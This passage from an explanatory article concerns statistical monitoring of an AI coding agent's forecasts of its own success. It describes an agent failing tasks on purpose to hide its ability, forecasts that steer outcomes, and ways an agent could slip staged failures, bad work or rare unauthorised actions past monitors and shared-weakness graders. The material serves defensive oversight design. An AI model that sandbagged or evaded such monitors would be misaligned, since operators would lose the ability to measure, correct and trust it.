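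An operator that uses the outside forecaster from "Working out what an alarm means" already has a second forecaster. Suppose the agent states 0.70 on every task, while the outside forecaster correctly states 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.45 on hard ones. A calibration chart would not show that the agent can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, but the likelihood ratio typically passes 20 to 1 in favour of the outside forecaster after about 18 tasks. The ratio equals the capital of a bettor who started with $1 and used the outside forecasts to bet against the agent's, so the earlier guarantee on false alarms applies.

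Comparing forecasters is the most useful of these solutions for monitoring agents, but it requires at least one forecaster to be informed. The survey by Foster and Vohra cites a result that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass the test.

**A contract might separate experts from charlatans**, because a charlatan might decline a bet that an expert would accept. Earlier theorems ruled this out when experts simply know more, because any contract that attracts every expert also attracts every charlatan. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that a contract can work when expertise is the ability to find things out.

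Suppose a task has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right figure three times out of four. A contract pays a forecaster $35 to name the less likely outcome, with an $80 penalty if that outcome happens. A charlatan who considers the two figures equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so the contract is worth −$5 to him. The study cuts an expert's risk to 37.5%, which makes the contract worth $5 before the cost of the study. But a charlatan who is wrongly sure that the figure is 75% would accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter charlatans of every possible belief.

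The agents described earlier usually err by being overconfident, so those that should decline a contract would tend to accept it. A contract also works only if the payment affects the agent's behaviour. An operator could use one during training, where rewards shape behaviour, but for a deployed agent it is simpler to measure how well its forecasts separate successes from failures.

### An agent can make its forecasts come true

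All these theorems assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcomes, but an agent can. The agent described earlier has become able to complete 90% of its tasks but fails on purpose to keep its success rate at 0.70. Its forecast of 0.70 is therefore correct, although it conceals the agent's ability. The agent doesn't need a minimax strategy, because any test that passes informed forecasters has to pass it. Invented histories, reference tasks and a second forecaster don't change this, because the agent is well informed about what it will do.

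An agent can deliberately succeed less often than it is able to, but not more often, so it can hide an improvement much more easily than a decline.

Scoring rules can give an agent a reason to use its control over the outcomes it forecasts. A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, so the forecast affects the chance of a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that if the AI states one of them, the chance of a run equals that forecast.

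An AI that cared only about its expected Brier score would choose none of the three. With their formula, stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09. Stating that a run is certain raises its probability to about 95% and gives an expected score of 0.054, the best available. The AI would therefore announce a bank run that probably wouldn't have happened if it had stated 10%. The Brier score improves when outcomes are more predictable as well as when forecasts are more accurate, so the AI can improve its score by making the run almost certain.

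Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For questions with two possible answers, they can design scores that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence. They proved that their method can't do this for three or more answers. This favors yes-or-no questions, but an agent that carries out the task has far more influence over the outcome than a newspaper does.

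They also describe training methods that produce honest or nearly honest forecasts. One method repeatedly adjusts the forecaster to fit the outcomes its last forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing them. This removes the incentive to steer outcomes, but the forecast for the bank could still end up at either 10% or 90%.

### Separating accuracy from predictability

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models the same problem with audits added, and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) starts from forecasts of what would happen under each possible action. Suppose a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few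 cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

For the coding agent, the matching question would be "What is the chance that the tests pass if the agent makes a full attempt?" The operator can score the answer only on tasks where the agent did make a full attempt, and a strategic agent would hide whether it did. The method works better for conditions the operator controls, such as the time limit or the available tools.

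Boeken and colleagues proved that even with conditional questions, ordinary proper scores do not, in general, reward correct answers. They offer two remedies. The first ties the forecaster's score to how well things turn out for the user and adds a proper score on top. The second scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, without rewarding predictability.

The gap is easy to estimate if the operator can run a task twice from the same saved state. If p is the forecast and the two outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the score is

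(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability q, this score averages (p − q)². The average is zero both for an agent that states 0.90 and succeeds 90% of the time and for one that states zero and always fails, so an agent gains nothing by failing deliberately. When the coding agent's odds of success halve and it keeps stating 0.70, the average rises to 0.026. This score requires twice as many runs, and it is noisy and can be negative on a single task. It also gives the agent no incentive to succeed, so that incentive has to come from elsewhere.

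### Training on the monitored errors

An operator may want to train an agent to forecast better, as Hathidara did. His reward, one minus the Brier score, is highest when the agent's forecast is certain and correct, even if it forecasts its own failure. If this were the only reward and the agent could fail on purpose, its best policy would be to predict failure on every task and then fail. The operator therefore has to reward success too, and the balance between the two rewards matters.

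Suppose an agent would have a chance q of success if it tried, and it forecasts honestly. It can also fail on purpose and forecast zero. The reward is one point for success, minus a penalty for forecast error. With the Brier score as the penalty, the expected reward for trying is

q − q(1 − q) = q²

Deliberate failure earns zero, so trying is always better with this penalty. The table shows the expected reward for trying under this penalty and three alternatives. Where that reward is negative, the agent does better by failing on purpose.

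| Reward | q = 0.10 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.70 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy only (Brier) | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Success minus Brier score | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Success minus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Success minus logarithmic score | −0.23 | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

If the Brier score has a weight of one or less, a higher chance of success always brings a higher expected reward. With a weight of two, the agent earns more by giving up on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. The logarithmic score with a weight of one puts that cutoff at about 65%. Reducing its weight lowers the cutoff but never removes it, because the penalty rises too steeply as the chance of success increases from zero. For any bounded proper score, a low enough weight does remove the cutoff. The same is true of the logarithmic score if the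 operator limits forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

Rewarding calibration causes a different problem. Suppose a weather forecaster has given rain a 70% chance on ten days, and by bad luck it rained on only five. Rain is now 95% likely on each of the next five days. If she says so, her record for 70% forecasts stays at 50%. If she says 70% instead, the expected frequency rises to 9.75 days out of 15, or 65%, so her record looks better although her forecasts are worse. A calibration measure is called truthful if a forecaster can't expect to improve her result by misstating her probabilities. The usual measures, which group forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with how often it rained, aren't truthful. Proper scores such as the Brier score are truthful as long as she can't influence the weather, and saying 70% instead of 95% would worsen her expected Brier score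 for that day by about 0.06.

Even a well-designed reward makes the monitor less informative. Training strengthens whatever keeps the error low, which may be better knowledge, a flat forecast or outcomes that are easier to predict, and the operator can't tell which from the error alone. An operator who trains on forecasts should therefore use separate tasks for training and monitoring, preferably with different graders, and keep the deployed agent's alarms out of its rewards. The operator should also check that discrimination on fresh tasks improved along with calibration, and that the success rate didn't fall.

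### What makes hiding harder

The theorems apply to a single stream of forecasts and a charlatan who loses nothing by deceiving. In practice, an operator can record more than one stream, and an agent usually has to give something up to deceive the operator.

An agent whose success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.54 can hide the fall from a chart of its prediction errors by lowering its forecasts to match, but a chart of its successes would still raise an alarm. To avoid an alarm on both charts, it has to keep succeeding at 70% of its tasks, which means doing its assigned work about as well as before. This assumes a frozen baseline, since a moving baseline adjusts to a change that is slow enough.

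An agent can hide an improvement, but it has to fail many tasks on purpose. An agent able to complete 45 of its 50 daily tasks must spoil ten of them to bring its total down to 35. Ten of its 15 daily failures are then staged. If a reviewer recognises only one staged failure in five, reading ten failed runs gives about a 76% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the reviewer's chance of success is independent from one run to the next. If the agent makes its failures look natural, the reviewer may miss all of them.

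**Knowledge of the test.** A charlatan's strategy depends on the test, and Olszewski and Sandroni note in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that no strategy can pass every good test of forecasts and outcomes. An operator therefore gains something by keeping a few checks private and changing them occasionally. But the agent only needs to know how likely the operator is to use each check. A capable agent may be able to guess that forecasts should match frequencies, so secrecy is more useful for details such as which tasks are reference tasks. Each extra check also needs its own allowance for false alarms.

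**Independent graders.** An agent that can influence the recorded outcome can pass the monitor without changing the real one. Tests that the agent can't see or edit prevent the simplest form of this. When a model has to grade the work, adding a second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. If each grader passes 30% of bad work and their errors are independent, both pass only 9%. If they share a weakness, both may pass nearly 30%, and an agent that has learned to exploit that weakness could get even more bad work past them. Graders built on the agent's model are the most likely to share its blind spots, so the second grader should be a different model or a person.

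A second copy of the model makes the forecasts out of the acting agent's sight, so the agent doesn't know what forecast to match on a particular task. It can still guess the forecast, because it is the same model and would probably give a similar one. A different model's forecasts would be harder to guess, but that model may also know less about what the agent can do.

An outside forecaster corrected against the baseline can detect uninformative forecasts and unexplained changes, but it can't detect ability that the agent was already hiding during the baseline period. Comparison with other models can suggest such hiding. If several models of similar general ability complete 90% of the same reference tasks and this agent completes 70%, the operator has a reason to investigate. The agent may simply be worse at those tasks, since models of similar overall ability often have different strengths.

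If the operator randomly selects tasks to check after the work is finished, the agent can't know in advance which ones will be checked. Suppose the agent does something unauthorised on 2% of its tasks, but the tests still pass, so neither the forecasts nor the outcomes change. A person who reads five randomly chosen tasks a day and recognises such an action four times out of five will take 12 or 13 days on average to find the first one. By then the agent will have done it about a dozen times. Reading ten tasks a day would halve the wait.

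An agent that takes only one unauthorised action is much harder to catch. If the operator checks five of 50 tasks, the chance of discovering that action is 10% × 80%, or 8%. Statistical monitoring relies on repetition, so for an action that would do serious harm the first time, the operator has to restrict the agent's permissions or require approval beforehand.
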